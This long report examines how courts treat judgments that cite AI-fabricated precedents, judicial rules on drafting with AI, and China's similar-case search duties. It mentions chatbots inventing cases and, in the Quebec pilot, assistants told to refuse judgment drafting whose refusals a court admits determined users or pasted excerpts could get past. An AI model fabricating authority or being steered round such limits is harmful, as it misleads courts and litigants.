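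Mittal (2026) calls such judgments "void" in *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct*. Strictly, a void decision never had any legal effect, so people could ignore it without asking a court. The judges probably did not mean that, since they also said courts must set these decisions aside. The order against Essel had stood for almost two years, and an Indian insolvency order puts an outsider in charge of the company. If the order had never had legal effect, everything that person did would be open to challenge.

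"An iota" is also hard to take literally. A judge may read a brief that cites a fake case and never mention that case in the decision. If the fake case still counts as entering the decision-making process, a party who expects to lose could plant one in its own filing and later demand a new hearing. The court reduced this risk by declaring it misconduct for a lawyer to cite such cases without checking them, but that does not deter people who represent themselves. A narrower reading that covers only material the judge relied on would fit the facts of the Essel case and avoid this problem.

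A year earlier, the Georgia Court of Appeals had also vacated the order refusing to reopen Nimat Shahid's divorce, but it announced no general rule. It sent the case back for a new hearing without saying whether she should win. That made sense because her claim depended on how hard her husband had tried to find her, which a trial judge has to decide from evidence.

### Courts that let the result stand

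In a Vijayawada land dispute, a trial judge cited four nonexistent precedents. According to Verdictum's *Supreme Court Takes Note Of Use Of Fake AI-Generated Precedents*, the Andhra Pradesh High Court decided the case on its merits and upheld her order, finding that she had applied the right legal principles. It treated the false citations separately, as a reason to warn judges about AI, and told trial courts to prefer "actual intelligence over artificial intelligence."

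The dispute suited this approach because a higher court can decide from the law alone, without hearing witnesses, whether objections to an inspector's report can wait until trial.

Under the Supreme Court's later judgment, in July, the Vijayawada order would have to be set aside even if every legal principle in it was correct, because its four fake cases are well over the judgment's threshold of an iota.

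In the South African school dispute, the father's lawyers argued that, whatever had caused the errors, the acting judge had clearly not considered the judgments he cited, and another judge should hear the case afresh. The appeal court refused. South African courts have long held that an appeal is against the order, not the reasons for it, so the appeal judges could decide the question again themselves. Broughton (2026) adds that the order only kept the children at their existing school.

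Judge Ingrid Opperman wrote separately that the order would not have stood, even with a correct result, if she had been able to conclude that the reasoning was AI-generated and "the true decision-maker was a machine." She would then have held that the father's rights were infringed, because he was entitled to have a court hear him.

Unlike the Indian rule, which is about false citations, this rule is about delegated judgment. It is the better rule in principle, but the father could not use it because he could not get evidence of how the acting judge had drafted the decision.

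The English High Court also applied a version of the materiality test when it let the prosecution of a 14-year-old boy continue.

### The best argument for each rule

The first argument for the materiality test is that litigants want a correct result soon, at a cost they can afford. If a higher court already knows the right answer, a new hearing only delays it. Most of that delay falls on the winner, who may have had nothing to do with the fake citations. In the South African case, two children would also have waited even longer to learn where they would go to school. Judges misquoted cases long before chatbots existed, and appeal courts did not order a new hearing each time.

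The best argument for the voidness rule is that litigants have a right to more than a correct result. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Gomez v. United States* (1989), where a magistrate judge had presided over jury selection without the legal authority to do so. The court refused to consider whether this had made any difference, because it held that defendants have a basic right to a trial run by someone with the authority to run it. A litigant whose judge signed an unread AI draft could similarly argue that the person with the authority to decide the case did not decide it.

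The comparison is imperfect because a careless judge still has the authority that the magistrate judge lacked. A fake case proves that nobody looked up that citation, but it is only modest evidence that the judge delegated the decision. The judge may still have heard the witnesses and thought hard about the outcome, then let a clerk or a chatbot find the precedents.

A hypothetical eviction case helps in evaluating both rules. A landlord sues to evict a tenant for unpaid rent, and the tenant asks the judge to dismiss the suit because the landlord's notice arrived a day late. The judge refuses, citing two cases in which a one-day delay made no difference because the tenant already knew about the claim. Neither case exists, but several real cases support the same conclusion, so the outcome is correct.

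Under the materiality test, the appeal court finds real cases that support the order and upholds it. The landlord gets the flat back without further delay. The tenant, who paid for the appeal and showed that the judge cited nonexistent cases, gains nothing. The next tenant's lawyer may well decide that checking citations is not worth the time. Courts would then learn of fewer errors, because losing parties have found most of the known ones.

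Under the voidness rule, the tenant gets a new hearing and loses again, this time on the basis of real cases. Meanwhile, the tenant stays in the flat for several more months at the expense of the landlord, who may not have seen the fake citations until the judge issued the order. Tenants' lawyers now have a strong reason to check every citation, even when their clients deserve to lose.

For this order the materiality test seems better, provided the court makes someone other than the tenant pay for the appeal. But the example assumes that the law allows only one answer. If the judge may instead excuse a late notice when that would be fair, an appeal court can say that a careful judge could have excused it, but not that this judge would have done so after learning that there was no precedent for it.

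American law already treats officials' decisions differently from judges' for this reason. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that judges may uphold a decision left to an agency's judgment only on the grounds the agency gave. They can't substitute better reasons, because the choice belonged to the agency. The same opinion confirmed that an appeal court can uphold a lower court's correct decision even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons. But the logic of *Chenery* applies equally where a trial judge has a real choice to make, and a new hearing is the safer remedy in those cases.

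| The eviction order | Materiality test | Voidness rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two fake cases, and the law allows only one result | Stands | New hearing, same result |
| Two fake cases, and the judge had a choice | Stands if the court assumes the judge would have chosen the same way | New hearing, result uncertain |
| Genuine cases only, in an AI draft the judge never read | Stands | Stands |

The last row is the troubling one because the judge did the least work of the three and the tenant gets nothing under either rule.

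The outcome of an appeal also depends heavily on who has to prove whether an error did harm. In American civil appeals, the party attacking a decision normally has to show that it did. In criminal appeals over many constitutional errors, the prosecution has to show beyond a reasonable doubt that it did not. Courts could keep the materiality test for fabricated authority but put the burden on whoever defends the decision. The landlord in the example would meet that burden easily if the law allowed only one result, but would struggle if the judge had a choice.

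### The Fifth Circuit's ruling on Judge Wingate

On August 31, 2026, the Fifth Circuit heard Mississippi's appeal in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, in which Judge Henry Wingate had blocked the state's law on diversity programs. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appeal judge asked whether the panel could confidently find that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. That question puts the burden on the side defending the order.

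Rob McDuff, the lawyer for the teachers and students who had challenged the law, told the judges that the errors in the AI draft should not count because Wingate had decided to block the law before the draft was written, according to the Star Herald. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) quotes him as conceding that the matter was serious but adding that "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate" to grant the restraining order.

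McDuff may be right, but a lawyer outside chambers could not have known when Wingate made his decision unless Wingate had announced it in court. A clerk who drafts with AI is also less likely to discover that an opinion "won't write," because the software can nearly always produce a paragraph that sounds good enough.

Wingate had treated the errors as much less serious. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he relied on Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets judges correct clerical mistakes and oversights. He also pointed out that neither side had asked him to dissolve or change the restraining order. The law firm Ropes & Gray quotes his ruling that a court need not "preserve superseded orders containing clerical errors once corrected."

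A clerical mistake is typically a wrong date or a miscopied sum. In his October 2025 letter, Wingate blamed "the posting of a draft opinion instead of a final one," which would be a clerical mistake if a sound final version had existed. But the corrected version still contained an invented case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*.

The panel ruled on October 22. Judge Jerry Smith, joined by Judge Kurt Engelhardt, found "extraordinarily grave errors," vacated the injunction and directed the district's chief judge to reassign the case. In passages quoted by Arrington (2026) in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and accused Wingate of issuing "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications." He also wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent," had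 ignored and manipulated the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda.

The remark about the AI agent is a jibe rather than a finding. Robinson notes that the panel relied on Wingate's own explanation of how the errors arose, and nothing in that explanation suggests that software chose the outcome. If the judges had seriously believed that it did, they would have had a much bigger problem than sloppiness to address.

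The panel seems to have vacated the August 2025 preliminary injunction mainly because of legal error. Mississippi was appealing that injunction, but the fabrications the panel listed were in the two versions of the previous month's restraining order. Robinson reports that the majority faulted Wingate for misreading Supreme Court precedent. The state had argued that he skipped the analysis required for a facial challenge, which is an attack on a law as a whole rather than on its use against a particular person. The panel also spent ten pages telling the next judge how to read the statute and what law to apply, which would have been unnecessary if false citations were the only defect.

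The fabrications mattered more to the decision to change judges than to the decision to vacate the injunction. Ten days before the hearing, the Fifth Circuit's clerk told the lawyers in writing to prepare to argue about reassignment because of the AI errors. Without the invented plaintiffs, the court would probably still have vacated the injunction for its legal mistakes but sent the case back to Wingate.

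Appeal courts seldom reassign a case to a new judge, and the panel called the power extraordinary. The Fifth Circuit has two tests for when to use it. Under the stricter one, the court considers whether the original judge would find it hard to set aside views the appeal court has rejected, whether a new judge is needed to preserve the appearance of justice, and whether the change would waste too much work. Under the more lenient one, it considers whether an outside observer might reasonably doubt the judge's impartiality. The panel found both tests were met.

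Wingate's handling of the errors probably hurt him as much as the errors themselves. Anthony Shults, who argued for the state, told the panel the problem was that Wingate had called the errors merely clerical and had not responded to the state's request for an explanation. The case was also heading for a bench trial, so Wingate, rather than a jury, would have had to decide the facts and which witnesses to believe. He had already signed an order that cited declarations from four people who may not exist.

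Removing a judge from a case is an old remedy. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit removed a Mississippi federal judge from a state lawsuit against the utility Entergy for taking too long to rule on motions (Lee, 2016, *5th Circ. Removes Judge From Miss. AG's Entergy Suit*).

Judge Catharina Haynes wrote a three-sentence concurrence and joined only the opinion's final paragraph. That paragraph vacates the injunction, sends the case back and orders the reassignment, so all three judges agreed on the result. But Haynes did not endorse the "botch job" passage, the account of the fabrications or the ten pages of instructions, and she did not say why. Her only stated concern was that teachers should remain free to teach students not to discriminate, as set out in Title VII, a federal civil rights law. The rest of the opinion still binds the next judge because the other two judges formed a majority.

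Mississippi can now enforce the law while the case continues, although the challengers may ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the appeal. The ruling hurt teachers and students most, though they had no part in the clerk's use of Perplexity. They might have lost the injunction anyway because of the legal errors, but they will certainly lose time while a new judge learns a case that was already well into the exchange of evidence.

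The panel imposed no sanction on Wingate, but an appeal only decides what happens to an order. The federal courts handle judicial misconduct through a separate complaint process.

### Error or misconduct

In February 2026, in the Vijayawada case, the Supreme Court of India declared that a decision based on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct, and that legal consequences would follow. This was a significant step because judges are not normally disciplined for getting the law wrong. Appeals exist to correct those errors, and a judge who feared punishment for every reversal would be less independent. The court brought in the Attorney General, the Solicitor General and the Bar Council of India, and appointed a senior lawyer, Shyam Divan, to assist it. It did not punish the trial judge at that stage.

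In July the same two justices used milder language about judges. They said it was misconduct for a lawyer to cite such material without checking it, but "a serious lapse" for a judge to rely on it. They asked the Bar Council to set up a committee, write guiding principles and prescribe disciplinary action for lawyers. Thyagarajan mentions no equivalent order for judges. In India the High Courts discipline trial judges, so each High Court can presumably decide how severely to treat such a lapse.

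The softer wording may be wise. If an admission like the Vijayawada judge's leads straight to a misconduct finding, the next judge who relies on AI has a reason to hide it.

In South Africa, it is unclear who may discipline an acting judge. The Judicial Service Commission handles complaints about permanent judges, but Opperman wrote that it has no authority over acting judges because it plays no part in appointing them. In practice, the easy response is not to renew the appointment. As she pointed out, this puts no findings on the public record and does not protect the public from a lawyer who returns to practice.

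She therefore sent her opinion to the Legal Practice Council, which keeps its power over lawyers while they sit as judges. She called it the most effective forum available and said the council could later refer the matter to the commission's Judicial Conduct Committee. Still, it is odd for a lawyers' regulator to investigate how someone wrote a judgment, and Opperman thought that acting judges should in principle answer to the commission. Neither legislation nor a leading court decision has settled the point. She asked only for an investigation, in which Themba Khaba, the acting judge, will have a chance to explain himself.

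In the United States, anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge under a 1980 statute. The chief judge of the regional appeal court reviews it first and can dismiss it or appoint a committee to investigate. A council of judges can then reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning new cases to them. Only Congress can remove a judge with life tenure, by impeachment.

A chief judge can dismiss a complaint that is directly related to the merits of a ruling. A complaint that a judge cited a nonexistent case may look like an objection to the ruling, whereas a complaint that the judge signed an order nobody had checked is about conduct and has a better chance. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Complaint Against Judge in Trans Military Ban Case Tossed* (2025) describes a complaint that failed because it used the wrong procedure, in a case unrelated to AI. The Justice Department had complained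 about a judge's remarks at a hearing, and the chief judge dismissed the complaint, saying that the department should have asked the judge to step aside from the case. Most complaints are confidential, so outsiders may never learn whether anyone has filed one over an AI draft.

Lawyers who file fabricated citations can be fined and referred to their regulator. In *Shahid*, the Georgia appeal judges fined the husband's lawyer $2,500 but did not penalize the trial judge who had signed the order.

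A bill introduced in the New York State Senate in November 2026 would narrow that difference for state judges. Its sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, says it would be the first such law in the country and plans to push for it in the 2027 session. According to the Queens Daily Eagle, judges could still use AI, but issuing an order containing fabricated legal authority would be misconduct. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct, which can publicly admonish or remove judges, would decide how culpable the judge was, whether the fabrication affected the outcome, and whether to impose a sanction.

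Culpability is a sensible factor because it separates a judge whom an intern deceived from one who pasted in a chatbot's answer without reading it. The effect on the outcome is a more doubtful factor because it brings in the materiality test, which is poorly suited to discipline. The judge in the eviction example was just as careless whether or not genuine cases supported the order, and the commission might let that judge off because of luck.

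As reported, the bill covers only invented statutes and case law. If Wingate had been a New York judge, the bill would have applied to *Cousins* but perhaps not to the invented plaintiffs and declarations.

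## What written court rules allow judges to draft with AI

The New York bill would punish a judge after they issue an order that cites an invented case. Courts have also written rules that apply earlier, before a judge uses AI to draft text. Nearly all of these rules leave the decision to a human, but they differ or are vague on whether AI may write the explanation once the judge has decided.

Suppose a judge has heard a dispute between a homeowner and a builder over a leaking roof, and has written five bullet points: the builder promised a ten-year repair, the homeowner's account of that promise is more believable, the builder's expert was unconvincing, the homeowner complained too late about the chimney, and the builder owes $40,000. The judge pastes these into a chatbot and asks for ten pages of reasons.

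The judge has decided who wins and how much they get. But the chatbot will supply everything the ten pages need that isn't in the bullet points, including why the homeowner was more believable, which legal rule covers the late complaint, and how the damages add up to $40,000.

### Quebec's rule on reasons

Quebec's courts give the clearest guidance against drafting decisions with AI. Their joint guidelines, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (August 31, 2026), advise judges against using generative AI to draft any part of the reasons that analyses or justifies a decision. In the English wording given by CFJC Today, if using AI has the purpose or effect of "formulating the reasons for a decision, it must not be used." The guidelines also tell judges not to give an AI tool their notes on a pending case,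 so the judge in the roof case could not paste in the bullet points.

CFJC Today reported that Quebec judges may use AI to correct, revise, rephrase or translate text they have already written. The French text of the rules excludes draft judgments, an exception the news report left out. A Quebec judge may therefore have AI polish a speech but not a ruling, even one the judge wrote unaided.

The guidelines allow judges to use AI for some of the factual half of a judgment. A judge may use it to build a chronology from events the judge has already identified, or to produce a strictly descriptive summary of a witness's testimony. After checking and reworking the result, the judge may base the descriptive part of a text on it. To keep this work separate from reasoning, the guidelines distinguish descriptive selection, which restates what someone said and in what order, from normative selection,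 which decides what is relevant or credible. AI may help with descriptive selection, but only the judge may carry out normative selection.

That distinction works for a chronology but is much harder to apply to a summary. Reducing three hours of testimony to one page means leaving out nearly all of it and choosing what to keep by some standard of what matters. If the software's summary omits the builder's hesitation over the word "guarantee," that omission is a decision about relevance that the judge may never see.

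For now the problem is mostly theoretical, because the guidelines also bar confidential or identifiable data and advise against submitting recordings until the courts have evaluated a tool for that purpose. According to an attached checklist, very little material connected with a judge's deliberations falls outside these restrictions.

The guidelines are firmly worded, but they are recommendations and set no penalty. In their press release, Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the chief justices call the guidelines recommendations and also insist that generative AI cannot do the work of judging "même en partie" (even in part).

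### Drafting help that the judge has to verify

The US federal courts' interim guidance of July 31, 2025 is looser. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) told the Senate that it cautions against "delegating core judicial functions to AI, including decision-making or case adjudication." The guidance recommends that users independently verify everything AI generates and use extreme caution on novel legal questions. It also encourages each court to consider defining which tasks staff may use locally approved tools for.

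The judge in the roof case has delegated a core function only if writing reasons is one. The judge decided the case personally, and could fairly say that asking the software for the ten pages handed over no decision-making. On that reading, the guidance permits the request, provided the judge checks the result. A stricter reader could answer that explaining a decision is part of adjudicating a case. The summary does not settle the point. After reading it, Senator Chuck Grassley called for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent" policies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

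Judges in England and Wales have fuller guidance, last updated in October 2025. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) calls generative AI a "potentially useful secondary tool" and holds judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name. They must always read the underlying documents themselves. The guidance lists summarizing as a useful task but warns judges to check the summary, and it does not recommend using AI for legal analysis.

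The English guidance discourages using AI for legal analysis because "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning." This describes the tools of 2025, which have improved a great deal since then. It also refers only to public chatbots, while Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI* reported that Microsoft's private tool, Copilot Chat, was already on all judicial devices. An English judge with a better model and a private tool could argue that the objection no longer applies. That argument would not work in Quebec, where the objection is that a human should do the reasoning, however good the software is.

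The English judiciary has not closed this gap. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on October 9, 2026, leaves the 2025 guidance in place. It describes a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making."

Several other bodies have adopted principles that do not cover the ten pages, though they sound strict. Draft Council of Europe guidelines on generative AI in courts require that its output never be binding. No draft is binding until a judge signs it, so even an unread AI draft would meet this requirement. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Activities*, from Quebec's labour tribunal, the Tribunal administratif du travail, states that the administrative judge who examined a case decides it, much as the US Supreme Court put it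 in *Morgan* in 1936. The judge in the roof case met this standard by examining and deciding the case.

Texas Bar Practice's *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI* (2025) is more useful because it names types of documents. It lists drafting "routine administrative orders" and summarizing briefs and depositions as tasks that generative AI may help with. An order that moves a hearing date needs almost no reasons, so little is lost if software writes it. The ruling on the roof is plainly not a routine administrative order.

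### Approved tools and trained users

New York's state courts focus on who uses AI and which products they use. The New York State Unified Court System announced its interim policy in October 2025 in *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use*. According to the Queens Daily Eagle, judges and staff may use only tools on a list the court system has vetted, and only after completing a training course. CADE Project's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use* adds that the policy covers personal devices used for official work and that AI may support but never replace human judgment.

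These controls should prevent some of the accidents described earlier. Judge Neals' intern could not have used ChatGPT without either taking the course or breaking a clear rule. But a trained judge with an approved tool can still type in the five bullet points, because the training and approval requirements don't limit what a judge may ask the tool to write. Only the general principle about human judgment does, and it is as open to argument as its federal counterpart.

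In July 2025, California's Judicial Council approved a policy that lets each court either adopt generative AI or ban it (Clough, 2025, *California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges*). Two judges in neighbouring counties could therefore face opposite rules on using AI to draft the same decision.

A court can also try to build the limit into the software. From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 volunteer judges of Quebec's Superior Court tested nine AI assistants in Microsoft Teams. The court's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025) made training compulsory for the pilot and barred using the assistants to draft judgments "in whole or in part." Court staff instructed the assistants to decline requests to draft judgments, interpret texts or write legal opinions.

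The Superior Court of Québec acknowledged in its evaluation that these instructions "are not foolproof against determined users." They may also fail when users are not trying to get around them. One of the assistants was designed to rephrase and improve legal texts. If a judge pastes in a single paragraph, the assistant cannot reliably distinguish an excerpt from a memo from an excerpt from a judgment.

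| Rule | May AI turn the bullet points into ten pages? | What the answer depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quebec guidelines, 2026 | No | AI should not formulate reasons |
| Quebec pilot, 2025–26 | No, and the tool should refuse | Whether the tool recognizes the request |
| US federal interim guidance, 2025 | Probably, if the judge verifies everything | Whether writing reasons is a "core judicial function" |
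| England and Wales guidance, 2025 | Discouraged but not banned | How good the tools are |
| New York policy, 2025 | Unclear | The tool, the training and a general principle |
| Judge Neals' chambers, 2025 | Not if a clerk or intern asks | Who types the request |

As the Senate committee describes the ban in the last row, it does not mention the judge.

### Where editing becomes reasoning

Rules that allow AI to edit but not to reason assume that someone can tell the two apart. This is easy at the extremes. In April 2026, Sir Colin Birss, Chancellor of the High Court in England, described a clear case of editing. In family cases, where a published judgment often has to hide who the parties are, the judge first writes the judgment in the normal way. An AI tool then suggests changes to make it anonymous, and the judge accepts or rejects them, according to New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets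 out AI use on the Bench* (2026).

The judge writes the reasons before using the software, so this use carries little risk of delegating the decision to it. Quebec's guidelines would still rule it out for now, mainly because of confidentiality. The judge has to put a draft judgment full of real names into an AI tool, and Quebec's courts say they have no secure, approved tool for that.

Uses between these extremes are harder to classify. In the roof case, one bullet point says that the judge believes the homeowner about the ten-year promise. Asking a chatbot to correct the spelling changes nothing of substance, but if the judge asks it to make the point more convincing and it has the case papers, it might write that the homeowner's account was consistent and fits the emails the two sides exchanged that spring. The judge checks the emails, finds that they do fit, and keeps the sentence.

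The sentence is now accurate, and the judge has obeyed every rule about verification. But perhaps the judge believed the homeowner because the builder gave an evasive answer in the witness box, which the published reasons don't mention. The builder's lawyer will then spend the appeal arguing about emails that didn't affect the outcome, and nobody will examine whether the answer was really evasive.

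Any rule that permits AI drafting subject to verification has a weakness, because a judge cannot reliably verify the reasons in a draft. A judge can check a citation against a law report and a fact against the file, but no document shows whether a stated reason was the actual reason, and the judge's own memory is unreliable after reading a persuasive alternative. Quebec's guidelines list this among the risks judges should recognize, calling it cognitive anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first version one sees.

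A workable test would be whether the software's version contains any fact, authority or inference that was not in the judge's own text. Correcting grammar or removing names passes, but turning five short bullet points into ten pages fails because the judge supplied perhaps 50 of the several thousand words.

The Quebec trial gives some evidence on ordinary editing. The writing assistant accounted for 479 of the 893 recorded sessions, more than the other eight tools together, and 17 of the 19 judges who answered the final survey had used AI to revise or rephrase text. Separately, the court's evaluators tested the assistant on ten sample texts and gave it 9.8 out of 10 for keeping the original meaning. That is reassuring about routine prose, though the sample was small and the court did the marking itself. A change in meaning that is trivial in a memo could also matter in a finding about who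 was lying.

No judge in the survey reported that AI had influenced a decision, but several said the software's wording was sometimes better than their own. A judge who adopts that wording may also adopt a slightly different idea without noticing, and the survey cannot detect this. The judges were volunteers, and the court dropped its planned control group.

### Disclosure, records and enforcement

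Under the English guidance, judges usually need not tell the parties that they used AI, because they "are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment. This treats the software like a clerk, whose help judges do not normally describe either. But the ten pages in the roof case are the judgment itself, not preparatory work, so the exemption, read closely, may not cover them, though it does not require judges to disclose them.

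The US interim guidance recommends that users consider whether to disclose AI use, and to whom. Quebec's guidelines create no duty to tell the parties. Judges using the checklist consider whether a "hypothetical disclosure" of the planned use would damage public confidence. This is a reasonable private check, but it gives the parties no information.

Courts ask more of the people who appear before them than of their own judges and staff. Under the English guidance, a judge who suspects that a litigant has used a chatbot may ask whether they did and what checks they made. The guidance lists warning signs, such as unfamiliar citations and text that seems highly persuasive but contains obvious errors on closer reading. A litigant could look for the same signs in a judgment but has nobody to ask whether the judge used AI. In Canada, a survey of courts by the magazine Canadian Lawyer found 21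 with AI guidelines for lawyers and litigants, but only three that said they had rules for law clerks.

Records such as Kerala's audits would help in a later dispute. One question on Quebec's checklist is whether the judge has kept a record of their own work from before they consulted the tool. Such a record is arguably better evidence than a log of the chatbot's answers, because it would show what the judge thought first. In the roof case, the record would be the bullet points, and comparing them with the ten pages would show how much the software had added. But judges do not have to use the checklist.

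During the Superior Court's trial, the platform automatically counted sessions and questions for each tool. Judges opened the writing assistant 479 times. The counts do not show what resulted from individual exchanges, which the court lists among the study's limitations.

Better logs would create a different problem, because someone would have to read them. The Quebec trial ran in the justice ministry's computing environment, and the ministry belongs to a government that is often a party in the same courts. The Superior Court worried that even the ministry's technical choices might influence how the tools behaved. It would have much stronger reason to object if officials could read a judge's questions about a pending case.

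Governments elsewhere have mostly left judges' use of AI to the courts. When a member of the House of Lords asked in December 2025 what safeguards applied to AI in the English courts, the minister, Baroness Levitt, began her answer with "The independent judiciary have their own procedures and policies," as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025). That leaves senior judges to supervise their colleagues. They have issued guidance, but they do not routinely inspect how a colleague drafted a judgment, and an appeal court sees only the finished text.

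Rules about which tools judges may use are the easiest to enforce, since a court can block unapproved websites on its own computers, though not on a judge's phone. Some breaches will be accidental. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) warned that some judges "may be employing generative AI without realizing it," as an English prosecutor apparently did by searching the internet.

### The arguments for permissive and strict rules

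Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, is the most prominent advocate of permissive rules. In his speech *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026), he argues that AI will reach every aspect of judges' work and deliver justice more quickly and "at more proportionate cost." He also predicted in the speech that dedicated programs would decide many routine cases "as reliably as human judges," according to Local Government Lawyer's *Routine judicial decision-making “will be informed or directed by machines”*. *‘Work with the grain’* (Neilson, 2026) reports that in August he told an audience in Sydney that lawyers have "no choice but wholeheartedly to embrace and adopt" AI, partly for the sake of access to justice.

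Delay is a serious argument for letting judges draft with AI. A homeowner in a dispute with a builder over a leaking roof may wait months for a judgment because the judge has thirty others to write. If AI cut the writing from two days to half a day, everyone in the queue would benefit, including people with more urgent cases. Without AI, an overworked judge might give only a few lines of reasons, and the builder would learn more from ten pages.

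Longer reasons are an improvement only if they are the judge's own. Otherwise, the builder may not learn anything true from them. An appeal court can review three honest lines about an evasive answer, but ten pages about emails may mislead it.

How much time AI saves is also uncertain. After two months of the Quebec trial, 13 of 17 judges reported moderate or significant time savings, but about two-thirds said their workload had stayed the same. They were not supposed to use the tools to draft judgments, which is probably where most of the savings would come from. Quebec's guidelines warn that checking everything can cancel out the apparent gain. If so, a judge who saved a lot of time probably didn't check much.

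A better argument for permissive rules is that judges without an approved tool may turn to consumer chatbots, as some in Quebec had already done. Participants in the trial named the secure environment as the main advantage of the court's assistants. They also warned that judges could switch to more capable commercial tools if the court's versions stayed weak. The court recommended loosening the writing assistants' settings and offering the tools to all judges who volunteered. Four months later, the joint guidelines stated that judges had no approved tool.

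Those who favour strict rules worry more about authority than about errors. Dame Victoria Sharp, head of the High Court's King's Bench Division, sees real prospects of efficiency and better access to justice, but warns that opaque "black box" processes could undermine the values that give the law its legitimacy (Sharp (2025), in *Speech by the President of the King’s Bench Division*). Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, welcomes AI for summarizing large volumes of material but thinks it should never replace humans in judging (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*).

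The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of cases. Vos' prediction concerns routine disputes, where the law often allows only one result and the reasons are close to a formula. In the roof case, the judge had to decide whom to believe. A rule that let AI draft routine decisions but not decisions that depend on whom the judge believes would keep much of the saving with few drawbacks, and the Texas list is already a step toward such a rule. The rule would have to define "routine" tightly enough that a judge with a backlog could not apply it to other cases.

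Permissive rules also depend on having enough people who can check the drafts. Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, argued in November 2026 that some lawyers should train without AI so they can supervise it later. *Sales* (Hilborne, 2026) reports his prediction that AI may lead to a smaller, better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges. A generation that has always started from a finished draft would have less experience of opinions that "won't write." Members of a smaller cadre would also each have more drafts to check, so they would be less likely to read each one carefully.

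## China's court AI systems and the duty to explain departures from them

Since 2022, a claim has circulated outside China that judges there must consult an AI system before they rule and must give written reasons if they reject its advice. Such a rule would create extra work for judges who disagree with AI, whereas most rules in other countries create extra work for judges who use it, such as checking citations or keeping a record.

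The claim was mostly wrong when it first appeared. Later rules have made part of it more accurate, but they require judges to consult a database of selected cases.

### How the claim arose

The Decoder, a technology news site, took the claim from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. Chen reported in the newspaper's article *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, said AI had a role in every verdict. Chen's source was an engineering journal article whose lead author, Xu Jianfeng, ran the court's information centre.

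*A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a journal article, is mainly about connecting a very large number of court computer systems. It mentions no duty to consult AI or to explain rejecting its recommendations. It reports that court software "can" offer judges recommended laws, similar cases, drafting help and error checks. It also reports that the network reaches every judge's desk, which may be the source of the phrase "a role in every verdict".

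Xu and colleagues describe tens of thousands of separate AI systems in China's courts, rather than a single one for all judges. Budget rules make each court pay for and build its own, so a judge in one city may have tools that a judge in the next city lacks.

Some of the numbers also changed between the journal and the newspaper. Xu and colleagues claim that judges' clerical desk work fell by more than 30%, but Chen reported that their average workload fell by over a third. Xu and colleagues also estimate that the public saved about 200,000 person-years from 2019 to 2021. Chen reported this as 1.7 billion "working hours," which matches the journal's estimate only if a person-year includes every hour of the year, day and night.

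### What judges have to search and record

The rules closest to the claim concern similar cases. Chinese judges apply statutes, and earlier judgments generally do not bind them. But the Supreme People's Court wants courts to decide similar cases alike, and in 2017 it told them to set up compulsory searches for such cases. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court to require prior case search* (2017) notes that many judges were already doing these searches, but that readers of their judgments could not tell because judges could not cite most of the cases they found.

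Guidance that took effect on July 31, 2020 set out when judges must search for similar cases. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2020), a judge must search if the legal rule is unclear or unsettled, if the case is going to a meeting of judges or the court's adjudication committee (a group of senior judges), if a court president or division head asks, or in other relevant situations. Beijing's courts had gone further in 2019 by requiring searches in all ordinary civil cases (Wang and Sun, *Commentary on Supreme Court’s Guiding Opinions on Similar Cases*, 2020).

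The judge in charge of the case is responsible for the search and its accuracy. A keyword search is enough, so a judge can comply without AI. In practice, someone else often does the searching. Yuan (2022), in *How "Case Law" Works in the Chinese Courts*, describes doing it as an intern in three cities. The judge's assistant usually reviewed the results before passing them on.

When a search is compulsory, the judge must describe it in the case file. According to Wang and Sun, the description must include who searched, when, on which platform and by what method, the results, and the disputed issues in the pending case. The guidance requires this whether or not the judge follows the earlier cases.

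The duty to give reasons is narrower. The Supreme People's Court formally selects certain decisions as guiding cases for lower courts to "refer to." If a prosecutor or a party relies on one, the judgment must state whether the court referred to it and why. For other cases, the judge may respond less formally, for instance by explaining the point aloud at the hearing. That exception is broad because parties submit ordinary judgments most often, according to Han (2024), in *The Procedure and Method for Judges to Respond to Similar Cases*.

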